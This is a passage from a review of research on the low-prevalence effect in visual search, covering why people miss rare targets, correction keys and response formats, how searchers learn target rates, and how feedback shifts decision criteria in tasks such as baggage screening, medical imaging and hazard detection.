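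Moran and colleagues fitted this model to more than 100,000 trials from three search tasks, and it reproduced both the error rates and the full spread of response times. But targets appeared in about half the trials, so the fit does not show how prevalence affects the quit unit. In his simulation, Wolfe also tried rules based on a probability of quitting, and they produced results comparable to those of a quitting threshold. Ordinary response times may therefore not be enough to tell these rules apart.

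These rules all describe how a person ends a trial, but someone monitoring a radar screen or a security video has no trial to end. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues reasoned that if early quitting causes most misses, the low-prevalence effect should be much smaller in such a task. In the moving version of their task, 24 letter-like shapes drifted across the screen for 24 minutes. One left and another entered every quarter of a second, and people pressed a key only when they saw the target. In the static version, each display stayed on the screen for six seconds regardless of the person's answer. Targets appeared in 10% or 40% of the six-second periods.

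People missed more targets in the moving version, but the low-prevalence effect was about as large in both versions. The same was true in a second experiment, where people looked for Ts and Ls at once and one letter was common and the other rare. As in Hout and colleagues' work with teddy bears and butterflies, early quitting cannot explain why people missed the rare letter more often.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues propose that the low-prevalence effect comes from the activation threshold, which in the 1996 account determines which objects a person inspects. If rare targets need higher activation to be inspected, a person can pass over one and keep searching. This would also explain how most of the targets missed in Peltier and Becker's eye-tracking study could have gone uninspected even if early quitting was not the main reason.

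These findings are tentative for two reasons. The analysis kept only 80 of the 117 people who completed the moving version, compared with 113 of 118 for the static version, so the two groups may have differed in more than the task. The experiments also ran online without eye tracking, so people who missed a rare T may have looked straight at it but needed more evidence than the glance gave them.

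## Misses caused by answering "absent" too quickly

People can also miss a target they have noticed, because they press the key for "absent" before they can stop themselves. Fleck and Mitroff argued that many misses of rare targets are errors of this kind, which they called errors of action rather than errors of perception.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had attributed fast misses to early stopping, in which the person answers before seeing the tool. Fleck and Mitroff proposed instead that the person has seen the tool, or is just about to recognize it, but their finger moves first. Both explanations predict the same fast misses, so response times cannot show which is right. But someone who has noticed the tool should be able to correct their answer.

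### A key for reversing the last answer

Fleck and Mitroff gave that option to ten of their 20 observers, who could press the Escape key during a trial to reverse their answer to the previous trial and then answer the current one as usual. The first two sections used the results of the other ten. All 20 did the same tool search at 50%, 10% and 2% prevalence.

| Prevalence | Misses without the correction key | Misses with the key, first answers | Misses with the key, after corrections |
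|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

The two groups' first answers did not differ reliably, so there is no sign that having the correction key made people more or less careful. After corrections, the miss rate no longer varied significantly with prevalence (p = .23).

Misses accounted for 94.4% of the observers' corrections, which shows that they knew which answers to change. In the 2% block, only about one "absent" answer in 180 was wrong, so reversing answers at random would almost always have made a correct answer wrong.

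Even the observers without the key seem to have noticed some of their mistakes. In the 2% block, they were 161 milliseconds slower on the trial after a missed tool than on the trial before it, though nobody had told them about the miss. They were also 231 milliseconds faster on trials leading up to a miss than on trials leading up to a hit.

In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, letting observers correct their answers removed about two-thirds of the increase in misses when targets were rare. Misses rose from 8% to 27% in first answers and from 4% to 10% after corrections. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence does not influence errors in searches that people can correct, but that is a stronger claim than their data support. With ten observers and 20 rare tools each, the experiment had little chance of showing that a difference of six percentage points is real.

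Execution errors also occurred when targets were common. At 50% prevalence, observers corrected half of their misses. Corrected misses made up 4% of all targets at 50% prevalence and 17% at 2% prevalence, which suggests that rarity makes a common kind of slip more frequent.

If prevalence really made no difference once people could correct their mistakes, researchers could study missed tumors or weapons with far fewer trials by putting a target in half of them. Fleck and Mitroff suggested that this might be safe. They also urged researchers to pay less attention to prevalence in airport screening and more to cluttered bags, overlapping images and objects seen from unusual angles.

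### Harder searches

In three experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that letting observers correct their answers did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) concluded that pressing the wrong key, which they call a motor error, could account for part of the effect but not all of it.

The choice of images probably explains much of the disagreement. Fleck and Mitroff's objects lay apart on a white background, where most people can recognize a hammer as soon as they look at it. In an X-ray image of a suitcase, objects overlap, and a knife seen edge-on may appear only as a thin line. A searcher who never looked at the knife, or who mistook it for something else, has no reason to change an answer of "absent".

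The reply matters for real screening because execution errors are the least worrying kind of miss at a checkpoint. An airport screener who sees a gun but clears the bag by mistake can still stop the bag before it leaves the machine. If all misses of rare targets were like this, the low-prevalence effect would mostly be a problem in laboratories where the picture vanishes as soon as someone presses a key.

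Another way to test the idea is to slow people down, which should give them time to catch a wrong response. In a 2007 study, Wolfe and colleagues gave observers "speeding tickets" for answering too fast, but miss rates remained fairly high.

Fleck and Mitroff thought the test was inconclusive for three reasons. Observers had to track their own speed while searching, which gave them a second task. They may have avoided tickets by waiting before they began to search, and then searched just as hastily. And the delay may have been too short to overcome the urge to answer "absent".

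Rich and colleagues showed in 2008 that the effect of a delay differs between feature search and spatial configuration search. In a feature search, the target differs from everything else in one obvious property, and people usually notice it at once. In a spatial configuration search, the target and the distractors have the same parts in different arrangements, as with a T among Ls, so people have to inspect the objects a few at a time.

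Misses rose at low prevalence in both feature search and configuration search. When Rich and colleagues made people wait for a minimum time before answering, the effect disappeared in feature search but persisted in configuration search. They concluded that people made response errors in feature search but mostly ended configuration search too soon. A delay helps in feature search because people already know the answer. In configuration search, people may have stopped looking and waited until they could press the key.

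In their fourth experiment, Rich and colleagues put a target in every display and asked people which way it was turned. People made more errors on the rare orientation when there were only two possible orientations, but this effect disappeared when there were four orientations and four possible answers. One possible reason is that people fall into a habit more easily when they keep choosing between the same two keys. Because nobody could answer "absent", the experiment shows that people can make more errors on rare responses even when they don't have to decide whether a target is there. It does not show that four response options would help somebody who has to decide whether a bag contains a weapon.

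### Removing the "absent" key

If people miss targets because they get used to pressing "absent", removing that key should reduce misses. Researchers at Kyoto University tested this in two experiments, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Experimental Psychology* in 2026. Students looked for a T among Ls in displays of 12 shapes. Half of the students had one key for "present" and one for "absent". The other half pressed a key only if they found a T and otherwise waited for the display to disappear, a format psychologists call go/no-go.

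The analysis of each experiment included 40 students, 20 in each format, and none received feedback. Every student did 60 trials at 50% prevalence and 600 at 5%, so there were 30 targets at each prevalence. The table shows the miss rates.

| | Two keys, 50% | Two keys, 5% | Go/no-go, 50% | Go/no-go, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 9.0% | 31.5% | 15.2% | 24.8% |
| Experiment 2 | 15.5% | 30.7% | 3.3% | 11.5% |

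In the first experiment, the gap in miss rates between common and rare targets was less than half as large in the go/no-go format, largely because the go/no-go group missed more of the common targets. That group was not significantly better at finding rare ones.

The displays in the go/no-go format probably vanished too early. They lasted 2.0 to 2.9 seconds, while students who had two keys to choose from took an average of 2.1 to 2.7 seconds to answer "absent". Students in the go/no-go group missed 24% of targets when the display lasted less than 2.5 seconds and 17% when it lasted longer.

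For the second experiment, the researchers recruited new students and measured how long each one took to reject an empty display. They then kept the go/no-go displays on the screen for that long, 3.4 seconds on average, plus up to 0.9 seconds. The go/no-go group now missed far fewer targets at both prevalences and did not make significantly more false alarms.

The best evidence that repeated "absent" answers cause misses comes from comparing the two halves of the rare block. Students who answered with two keys missed 24% of the targets in the first 300 trials and 37% in the last 300, while their "absent" answers sped up from 2.1 to 1.6 seconds. The go/no-go group missed 12% in the first half and 11% in the second.

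Even so, misses in the go/no-go format rose from 3.3% to 11.5% when targets became rare, so a habit of pressing "absent" cannot be the whole cause. Whether the format reduced the low-prevalence effect in the second experiment also depends on the scale. Misses rose by 8 percentage points in the go/no-go group and 15 in the two-key group, but they more than tripled in the go/no-go group and only doubled in the two-key group. On the z scale used to calculate d′ and c, the average hit rate fell by 0.64 in the go/no-go group and 0.51 in the two-key group, so by that measure the effect was no smaller without the "absent" key.

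The format also changed how long people could search. In the rare block, a go/no-go display with no target stayed on screen for almost four seconds on average, whereas students with two keys answered "absent" after about 1.9 seconds. The extra time may by itself have prevented misses. It also lengthened the rare block from about 37 minutes to 57.

The Kyoto researchers acknowledge this problem and suggest varying the response format and the viewing time separately in future studies. They attribute the benefit mainly to the quitting threshold, which they think frequent "absent" answers lower. Quitting too early is different from an execution error, which happens after the person has found the T, but removing the key could help with both.

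### Why d′ and c cannot identify an execution error

d′ and c are calculated only from people's answers, so an "absent" pressed out of habit counts the same as one pressed because the person saw too little evidence. Fleck and Mitroff's correction group shows this problem, because the experiment recorded both people's first answers and the ones they took back.

The next table shows d′ and c, calculated from the group's average rates before and after corrections. Both calculations use the reported false-alarm rates, 0.80% at 50% prevalence and 0.03% at 2%. Observers reversed only five or six answers that were not misses, so corrections can have changed these rates very little.

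| | Miss rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, 50% prevalence | 8% | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| First answers, 2% prevalence | 27% | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| After corrections, 50% prevalence | 4% | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| After corrections, 2% prevalence | 10% | 4.7 | 1.1 |

The first answers look like a standard shift to a stricter criterion, with almost the same d′ and a much higher c. They closely resemble the results of the group without the key. But observers corrected nearly two-thirds of their misses at 2% prevalence, so they had enough evidence to reverse their own answers. From the first answers alone, a researcher would have concluded that those observers needed more evidence before accepting something as a tool.

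The two explanations can produce identical results. Suppose a person answers "present" when the evidence exceeds a cut-off, c. If a run of "absent" answers creates a habit that takes a further amount of evidence, h, to break, the person answers "present" only when the evidence exceeds c + h. Raising h by 0.8 has the same effect on hits and false alarms as raising c by 0.8, so only their sum can be estimated from the formulas.

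Pressing "absent" out of habit, whatever the display shows, does not by itself fit the results of the group without the correction key. Suppose that people at 2% prevalence judged each display exactly as they had at 50%, but on some trials pressed "absent" regardless. To raise the miss rate from 10% to 31%, they would have to do this on 23% of trials. Their false alarm rate would also fall by 23%, from 0.70% to 0.54%, which would mean about 53 false alarms in the group's 9,800 empty displays, but they made about six. The data could come from a habit that clear evidence can break, a stricter criterion, or both.

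The corrected answers suggest that people did become stricter about answering "present". If habit alone had suppressed false alarms at 2% prevalence, people who wrongly thought they had seen a tool would have changed "absent" to "present", and the false alarms would have reappeared. Instead, the correction group made about three false alarms in 9,800 empty displays, compared with the 78 expected from their rate at 50% prevalence. Even if the five or six other corrections had all added false alarms in the rare block, the total would have stayed below ten. Being able to correct answers removed most of the extra misses but left people much less willing to answer "present" when a target was absent.

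### Which searches each explanation fits

Execution errors are most likely when people recognize the target almost at once and answer quickly, over and over, with no chance to correct a mistake. Feature search and Fleck and Mitroff's search for tools both meet these conditions. Early stopping is a more likely cause of misses when people have to inspect objects one after another, such as when looking for a T among Ls.

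Eye-tracking research supports this division. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on X-ray baggage, reports that searchers look at fewer objects per trial as targets become rarer. In Peltier and Becker's eye-tracking study, people had looked at the target in only about a quarter of their misses, so at most about a quarter of the misses could have happened because someone recognized the target but pressed the wrong key.

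The two explanations overlap, however. Fleck and Mitroff suggested that late recognition might come from a sensory impression of the display that lasts briefly after the picture has gone. Someone could then stop searching too early, press "absent" and only afterwards recognize a tool they had not yet looked at. Early stopping would have caused that miss, but the person could still correct it. Such late recognition is more plausible for a hammer on a white background than for a T among similar shapes.

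Someone whose mind is wandering when a target appears may never notice it, and so is less likely to correct the miss. If Dewis and colleagues are right that people miss rare targets mainly through mind wandering, most misses should remain even when people can correct their answers. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, the chance to correct answers cut the miss rate at 2% prevalence from 27% to 10%, so mind wandering was probably not the main cause there. It could still matter more in longer or duller searches.

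In searches of overlapping X-ray images, a stricter criterion for answering "present" and stopping the search early are more likely causes of misses than slips of the finger. In Wolfe and Van Wert's baggage experiment at 98% prevalence, the frequent "present" answers did not get faster, which is also evidence against habit as the main cause.

Fleck and Mitroff did not expect their explanation to apply to radiology, where the pace is slower. They attributed radiologists' misses to misinterpreting what they see, scanning the image incompletely, and "satisfaction of search", in which a reader who has found one abnormality overlooks another. They called a direct link tenuous even for airport screening, because the images, pace and motivation all differ. They recommended letting screeners rewind the conveyor belt or look at an image again, so that they can catch a weapon they noticed a moment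 too late.

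## How searchers learn that targets are rare

Searchers can adjust to prevalence only if they have some idea of what it is. Somebody may tell them, a cue may come with each case, or they may work it out from the cases they have seen.

### A running estimate

One simple way to learn a rate from experience is to keep an estimate and correct it a little after every case:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

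The outcome is 1 if the trial had a target and 0 if it did not. The number α (alpha), between 0 and 1, determines how far one trial moves the estimate. Suppose α is 0.05 and a searcher starts by expecting a target on half the trials. One empty trial lowers the estimate to 47.5%, and 50 empty trials in a row lower it to about 4%. If a target then appears, the estimate rises to about 9%, and another 14 empty trials bring it back to about 4%.

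This rule is only an illustration, and 0.05 is a convenient value, not a measured one. Under the rule, each trial has its greatest influence on the next few trials, and then its influence fades. In *The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times*, Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe (2011) thought this plausible for real searchers, but added that measuring how fast the influence fades would be extremely laborious. Wolfe's simulation of quitting does not provide this rate either, because it takes the prevalence as given.

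### How many recent trials count

When Wolfe and Van Wert varied prevalence in a sine wave, changes in people's misses, criterion and quitting times lagged behind changes in the true rate. They estimated from the lag that people judge prevalence over about four dozen trials.

Ishibashi and colleagues looked for effects of shorter runs. Fifteen people searched simulated X-ray images of bags for guns and knives, with 300 trials at each of three prevalences. Nobody told them the prevalence, but they learned after each trial whether they were right. After each block, they estimated how often a target had appeared.

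| Actual prevalence | People's estimate | Miss rate | Time to answer "absent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 7% | 15% | 1.2 seconds |
| 50% | 55% | 6% | 1.5 seconds |
| 94% | 92% | 2% | 2.7 seconds |

People estimated the overall rate well. The researchers then compared trials within a block by how many of the previous ten had held a target. In the 50% block, for example, some runs of ten held three targets and others held seven. If people relied mainly on the last ten trials, they should have given up searching sooner after runs with fewer targets. Any such difference was too small to be statistically reliable, and the same was true when the researchers looked at the last 5, 7 or 20 trials.

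The effect did appear in a larger data set, in which 20 people each did 600 trials of a search for a T among Ls at 50% prevalence. They took longer to answer "absent" when seven of the last ten trials had contained a target than when three had. Each extra percentage point of local prevalence added about 2.8 milliseconds, the same slope as in the 50% block of the baggage search.

That slope gives a rough estimate of how many past trials searchers use to judge prevalence. Between the 6% and 94% blocks, the time to answer "absent" rose by about 17.5 milliseconds per percentage point, so a change confined to the last ten trials had about a sixth of the effect of a lasting change, as expected if searchers average over about 60 trials. An α of about 0.017 fits this better than 0.05, which would give the last ten trials 40% of the weight in the estimate. At 0.017, 50 empty trials would lower an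 estimate of 50% only to about 21%. The calculation treats the relation between prevalence and time as a straight line, which it is not, and the slope in the baggage search was not reliably different from zero.

Learning may depend on how many targets people have seen as well as how many trials they have done. Hon and Jabar (2018), in *Learning in the Target Prevalence Effect*, showed people one letter at a time and asked them to press a key for a particular letter, which appeared on 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of trials. People became slower to detect rare letters over the first ten targets, after which their speed was stable. When the rate changed from 10% to 40% or back halfway through a block, they adjusted within about ten targets.

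Ten targets take about 200 trials to appear at 5% prevalence but only 25 at 40%. With α at 0.017, about 65% of the old expectation would remain after 25 trials, so people in this experiment seem to have learned faster than the baggage searchers. But they did not have to search, and they detected at least 96% of the targets, so the result concerns response speed, not misses. Hon and Jabar also compared targets in groups of ten, which would hide any learning that took fewer than ten targets.

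Finding a target may have a separate, very short effect. Hollands (2024), in *A Behavioural Perspective of Visual Search and the Low Prevalence Effect*, tracked people's eyes at 50% prevalence and at 2% or zero. People made more searching eye movements in the 50% block, mainly because they searched harder on the first empty display after finding a target. Hollands attributes this to reinforcement, meaning that success strengthens the behavior that led to it. On this view, people search less when targets are rare partly because searching seldom succeeds, whatever they believe about prevalence. An effect that lasts for one trial would be hard to detect in an average over ten trials.

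### Expecting a target and having seen it recently

People have less reason to expect a rare target than a common one, and they have also found it less often recently. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*, separated these two disadvantages. Sixteen people searched for a T among L-like shapes. The displays alternated between a kind that contained a T 95% of the time and a kind that contained one 5% of the time, and people knew which kind was coming.

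In one condition, the T had the same color in both kinds of display, so finding it in the common displays could help people recognize it in the rare ones. In the other condition, the T in the rare displays had its own color, so people seldom found a T in that color. People's expectation of a target was the same in both conditions.

People looked at the T equally quickly in every case, but after looking at it, they were less likely to report it in the rare displays. Rarity reduced the odds of reporting it by a factor of about 2.7 with one color and about 8 with two. The second effect is twice the first on the logarithmic scale that Godwin and colleagues used, so they suggest that repetition and expectation may contribute equally. That split is very approximate because each person saw only about 16 rare targets.

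The experiment's result is also hard to explain with the simple learning rule. A T appeared on about every second display, so a single running estimate of prevalence would have stayed near 50%, and the rule would predict no low-prevalence effect. People must have learned a separate rate for each kind of display. A habit of pressing "absent" is also an unlikely explanation, because the correct answer switched on almost every display.

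What people know before they start can also make them less likely to miss a rare target. In *The influence of category representativeness on the low prevalence effect* (O'Donnell and Wyble, 2022), 44 students listed things that passengers may not carry onto a plane. Knives appeared on 23 lists and gas cans on none.

Other students then looked for forbidden items in sets of four photographs. Half the sets contained a target, and one kind of item made up 90% of the targets. Students missed 5% of knives when knives were common and 16% when they were rare. For gas cans, the miss rate rose from 12% to 55%. Gas cans may have been harder to recognize, but a second experiment used water bottles and fireworks, which students found equally easily when they were common. When these items were rare, students missed 29% of the water bottles and 40% of the fireworks, which fewer people had listed.

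O'Donnell and Wyble explain this with a model in which each kind of target has a level of activation, which starts higher for typical members of the category. Activation rises when the searcher finds that kind of target and decays a little on each trial when they don't, much like the running estimate. Finding any forbidden item also raises the activation of all the others, especially the more typical ones. The model is a diagram with no fitted numbers, so it predicts that rarity will reduce detection of fireworks more than of water bottles, but not by how much. They also cite Kramer and colleagues (2022), who found that recent experience strongly predicts whether people will identify the next target. Recent experience helps when the next trial resembles recent ones and hurts when it does not.

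### Cues before each trial

In *The prevalence effect is determined by past experience, not future prospects* (2010), Lau and Huang tested whether people would use information about the coming trial. They told people that one background color meant a 50% chance of a target and another meant 10%. In some blocks this was true, and in others targets appeared at a constant rate regardless of color. People took the colors into account when deciding how long to look, but their misses depended on the actual prevalence. In two further experiments the colors were always accurate, and misses still followed the overall rate rather than the color.

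In their second experiment, Ishibashi and colleagues showed a plus sign or an asterisk before each bag as a cue. In one block, targets appeared on 20% of trials overall, but on 50% of trials after one symbol and 6% after the other. In another block, targets appeared on 80% of trials overall, but on 50% after one symbol and 94% after the other. People had to learn what the symbols meant, and afterwards they gave roughly accurate estimates of the target rate for each.

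Both the cue and the overall rate of targets affected how long people searched. Within the same block, people gave up sooner after the 6% symbol than after the 50% symbol, so they were using the cue. But they searched longer after the 50% symbol in the block where targets were common overall than in a block with an overall rate of 50%, so they were not relying on the cue alone. The cue had no reliable effect on misses.

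By contrast, *Probability Cueing Influences Miss Rate and Decision Criterion in Visual Searches* (Ishibashi and Kita, 2014) found that cues changed both the miss rate and the criterion. The results likely disagree because the 2011 experiment had too few targets to detect a moderate effect on misses. In the 20% block, each person saw only about 12 targets after the 6% symbol, or 180 for the whole group. If people missed about 10% of targets, chance alone could produce a difference of five percentage points between the two symbols. The difference between 6% and 50% prevalence in the first experiment was nine points, so a cue with half that effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

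The strength of the cue may also matter. Lau and Huang's lower cue indicated 10% prevalence, which is not very rare. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (Tai, Grange and Honey, 2026) cites a result in which a cue for "extremely low" prevalence, such as 3%, did raise misses and lower false alarms. Ishibashi and colleagues also suggest that an explicit expectation may affect when people quit searching more than what they accept as a target, which would make the effect easier to see in search times than in errors.

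An accurate cue is also a poor test of whether misses depend on what people are told or on what they experience, because people can learn from the trials how often a target follows the cue. Lau and Huang's misleading colors are a better test, and in that test, misses depended on experience.

### Instructions against experience

Telling people that a target is likely can make them search longer, but there is little evidence that it overrides their own experience of how often targets appear. Instructions seem to work best when nothing in the task contradicts them.

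Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021), in *Great expectations*, varied one sentence in the instructions for a search in which every display held one or two Ts. They told 39 students to expect "0, 1, or 2" targets and 45 others to expect one or two. Half of the Ts were dark and easy to spot, and the other half were pale. The students did 297 trials of up to 15 seconds each, with no feedback on their accuracy. The table shows results for displays with a single target.

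| | Told "0, 1, or 2" | Told "1 or 2" |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, pale target | 30% | 17% |
| Misses, dark target | 9% | 6% |
| Search time when they missed a pale target | 9.4 seconds | 13.7 seconds |
| False alarms in displays with a pale target | 3.2% | 5.8% |

The gap in misses was there from the start and did not shrink over the nine blocks. Cox and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Without feedback, a searcher who misses a target counts the display as empty, so the learning rule records an outcome of 0 when it should be 1. A searcher who misses 30% of targets at a prevalence of 10% would come to believe the prevalence is 7%. Perceived misses have the opposite effect. In *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* (2012), people who received false reports about their misses made more false alarms and found more targets.

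However, the students who expected one or two targets were guaranteed at least one, so they knew that ending a search without finding any was always an error. Students told that 80% of displays hold a target would be less certain. Cox and colleagues also tested one group after the other instead of assigning students at random. They argue that this should have worked against their result, because the more successful group came second, and students who volunteer later in a semester tend to search less accurately.

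Tai and colleagues compared the effects of instructions and experience. In virtual burning buildings, 48 students played firefighters who had to remove explosive cylinders from among harmless ones of slightly different widths, then rescue a trapped person. Each building held 25 cylinders. Half of the students practiced with an average of two explosive cylinders per building, and half with six. In the test, half of each group faced two and half faced six. The researchers truthfully told the students beforehand whether to expect a similar number, a lot more or far fewer than in practice.

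The students who faced two explosives removed more harmless cylinders if they had practiced with six than if they had practiced with two, even though they knew there would be far fewer explosives than in practice. Among the students who faced six, the number in practice made no difference. An alarm and the threat of an explosion made the students feel more stressed but did not change the pattern. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, also found that the prevalence of disease in one block affected people's later decisions.

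In the firefighting experiment, an accurate warning did not cancel what people had learned in practice, but the warning may still have had some effect. Every student received an instruction, so the experiment did not measure how many harmless cylinders they would have removed without one. The wording was also vague, since "far fewer" could mean five or one. The students missed few explosives in any condition, probably because every building contained some and removing a harmless cylinder wasted only a little time. The experiment therefore cannot show whether telling people to expect many targets would reduce their misses after long experience of finding few.

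## Feedback, and the tasks where rare things are over-reported

In the experiments described so far, people usually became less willing to answer "present" when targets were rare. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found the opposite in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. Their participants saw dots one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and said whether each was blue. At first, half of the dots came from the blue half of the range. The researchers gradually lowered that share to 6% and never told participants whether their answers were right. As blue dots became rarer, participants began to call purple dots blue.

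The same thing happened with faces and research proposals. When threatening faces became rare, people started to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical proposals became rare, they started to judge innocuous ones unethical. Levari and colleagues called this prevalence-induced concept change, because the category widens as its clear members become rarer. The effect also occurred when the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 6% in a single step, and when the researchers warned people about it or paid them to resist it.

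In signal detection terms, these people adopted a more liberal criterion, whereas people searching for rare targets adopt a more conservative one. The number of objects on the screen does not explain the difference, because older vigilance experiments also found the low-prevalence effect with single items.

### The same dots with and without feedback

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, suspected that the difference came from the feedback people got on their answers. They showed blue and purple dots to 60 people online and analyzed the results of 51. Each person did 600 trials with feedback on each trial and 600 without. In both conditions, half of the dots in the first 200 trials came from the blue half of the color range, but only 10% did in the remaining 400. The researchers did not tell participants about the change.

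Once blue dots were rare, people called fewer dots blue with feedback and more dots blue without it. Sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same in both conditions. In a pilot version, the conservative shift with feedback was about twice as large as the liberal shift without it (1.2 versus 0.6 standard deviations).

In a second experiment, 48 people judged shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, and rounded shapes became rare. With feedback, people's criterion again became more conservative. Without feedback, it became more liberal only among people who did that condition first. Those who had just finished the feedback condition kept the conservative criterion they had learned there. Concept change therefore seems easier to disrupt than the low-prevalence effect.

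Feedback also made people miss clear targets. When blue dots were rare, people sometimes answered "not blue" to even the bluest dots, which a small shift in the boundary between blue and purple would not explain. Lyu and colleagues doubted that these were slips of the finger, because people who had not yet received feedback did not make them. They suggested that people were trading accuracy for speed, since answers were faster in the block where targets were rare, by 31 milliseconds in the dot experiment and 57 milliseconds in the shape experiment.

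### Why feedback might reverse the shift

People doing such a task can track how often they give each answer and, if they receive feedback, their errors. These two kinds of information pull their answers in opposite directions. Suppose, for example, that people call 85% of the dots from the blue half blue and 15% of the dots from the purple half blue, whatever the prevalence.

| In 100 trials | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence |
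|---|---|---|
| "Blue" answers | 50 | 22 |
| Misses | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| False alarms | 7.5 | 13.5 |

Without feedback, people can notice only that they now answer "blue" 22 times instead of 50. If they don't realize that blue dots have become rarer, they may think they have become too strict and start accepting borderline dots. With feedback, they learn that nine out of ten errors are false alarms, which they can reduce by answering "blue" less often. This account fits the finding that searchers report targets more readily when falsely told they have missed some.

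Caruso and colleagues put more weight on feedback about correct answers. When targets are rare, the most common feedback is that a "no" was right, which may strengthen the tendency to say "no". Without feedback, people may take a long run of "no" answers as a sign that they are missing something.

Concept change may not require people to doubt their earlier answers. Levari argued in 2022 that people judge each item by its place among the others they see. A borderline dot is one of the bluest in a mostly purple series, so people may call it blue.

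### Skin lesions, blood cells and faces

In applied tasks, low prevalence has made people more conservative with feedback much more reliably than it has made them more liberal without it. Wolfe's 2022 study, *How one block of trials influences the next*, collected decisions from 803 users of a medical image app, who judged whether a skin lesion was a melanoma or a harmless mole. Melanomas made up either 20% or 50% of the 80 images in each block. People who got feedback were stricter about calling a lesion a melanoma when melanomas were rare, but the criterion hardly changed when there was no feedback.

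Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, compared 25 novices with 21 professionals, most of them laboratory technologists. Blast cells are abnormal white blood cells that often indicate leukemia. Participants judged 360 images with feedback and 360 without, and in each set the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20% after 120 images. With feedback, both groups became stricter about calling a cell a blast cell, though the professionals' shift was smaller. The table shows the criterion without feedback in both studies.

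| Judgments without feedback | c at 50% prevalence | c at 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Blast cells, novices, before any feedback block | 0.04 | −0.09 |
| Blast cells, novices, after a feedback block | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Blast cells, professionals, before any feedback block | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Blast cells, professionals, after a feedback block | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Four of the five changes are liberal, but none is statistically significant. The blast-cell groups had only 9 to 13 people each, so a small liberal shift could have been missed, though a conservative shift as large as the one with feedback would probably have shown up.

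The skin-lesion study also measured how long the effect of feedback lasted. After a block with feedback, people were stricter in the next block if melanomas had been rare and more liberal if they had been common. Blocks without feedback had no reliable effect on the next one. The influence did not weaken with longer gaps between blocks, some of more than a day, and it was as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first. A running estimate that fades over about 60 trials would not produce this pattern. Wolfe compared the effect to learning a fact.

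Results with faces are less consistent. In these experiments, people decide whether two photographs show the same person, and the rare target is a pair that shows two different people, as when somebody presents another person's identity card. Caruso and colleagues report that Papesh, Heisick and Warner (2018) found the low-prevalence effect only when people received feedback, which they attributed to feedback revealing how rare mismatches were. Without feedback, they found a small shift the other way, with fewer misses and more false alarms. Another group also found a shift in this direction when nobody told people the base rate, but a third, Weatherford and colleagues (2020), found no significant change in criterion. Fingerprint examiners in a 2021 experiment by Growns and Kukucka showed a clear low-prevalence effect with feedback and no shift in either direction without it.

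### Hazards on the road

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed licensed drivers dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each clip contained a hazard that required an immediate response. Hazards appeared in 50% of the clips in one session and 4% in another. Separate groups of 16 drivers received feedback after every clip, feedback only when they missed a hazard, or no feedback on individual clips.

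| Feedback | Misses, 50% | Misses, 4% | c, 50% | c, 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every clip | 18.2% | 39.7% | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Only after a miss | 16.1% | 25.6% | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| None | 23.6% | 26.6% | 0.33 | 0.46 |

Full feedback had the effect we would expect if people try to avoid whichever error they make more often. The 4% session had 20 clips with a hazard and 480 without. At the error rates of the 50% session, each person would have made about 41 false alarms and four misses, but they actually made about seven false alarms and eight misses. The two errors did not balance in the 50% session, where people missed about 40 hazards and made only about 19 false alarms.

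The drivers who were told only about their misses received about 35 of these messages each in the 50% session and five in the 4% session. Compared with the group without feedback, they were more willing to answer "hazard" when hazards were common and about equally willing when hazards were rare. Much of their low-prevalence effect may therefore come from the 50% session, where frequent reports of misses encouraged them to answer "hazard". With 16 people in each group, some of these differences could be due to chance.

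The effect also persisted when drivers could correct their answers. In a group that had this option and full feedback, misses rose from 18.0% to 34.1%, so slips of the finger were not the main cause.

Kosovicheva and colleagues found no significant difference in misses or criterion between the sessions in the group without feedback. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reached a slightly different conclusion from the same data. They had 48 other drivers' ratings of each clip, from 0 (very safe) to 1 (very hazardous), and used them to estimate how dangerous a clip had to be before people called it a hazard half the time. When hazards were rare, this threshold rose significantly, by 0.30 with full feedback and by 0.13 without it. The ratings let them use differences between clips that counts of hits and false alarms ignore.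 Removing feedback therefore probably reduced the effect in this task without eliminating it, and there was no sign of concept change. Song and Wolfe suggest that road scenes may vary too much for concept change to appear.

With full feedback, drivers missed even the most hazardous quarter of the clips at least twice as often in the session with 4% prevalence as in the session with 50%.

### Searches for clear targets

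A dot can be more or less blue, whereas a letter is either a T or not. When targets are this clear, people can often learn that targets are rare without being told, because they can trust most of their own "absent" answers. Lyu and colleagues make a similar point about confidence, and observe that concept change is most reliable when a category has no clear standard, as with colors.

The evidence from search only partly fits this. Cox (2026), in a conference abstract titled *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, reports two searches for a T among Ls at 80% and 20% prevalence. With feedback, 106 people missed more targets and gave up sooner when Ts were rare. Without feedback, prevalence had no reliable effect on misses or search times among 98 other people, but they made more false alarms when Ts were rare.

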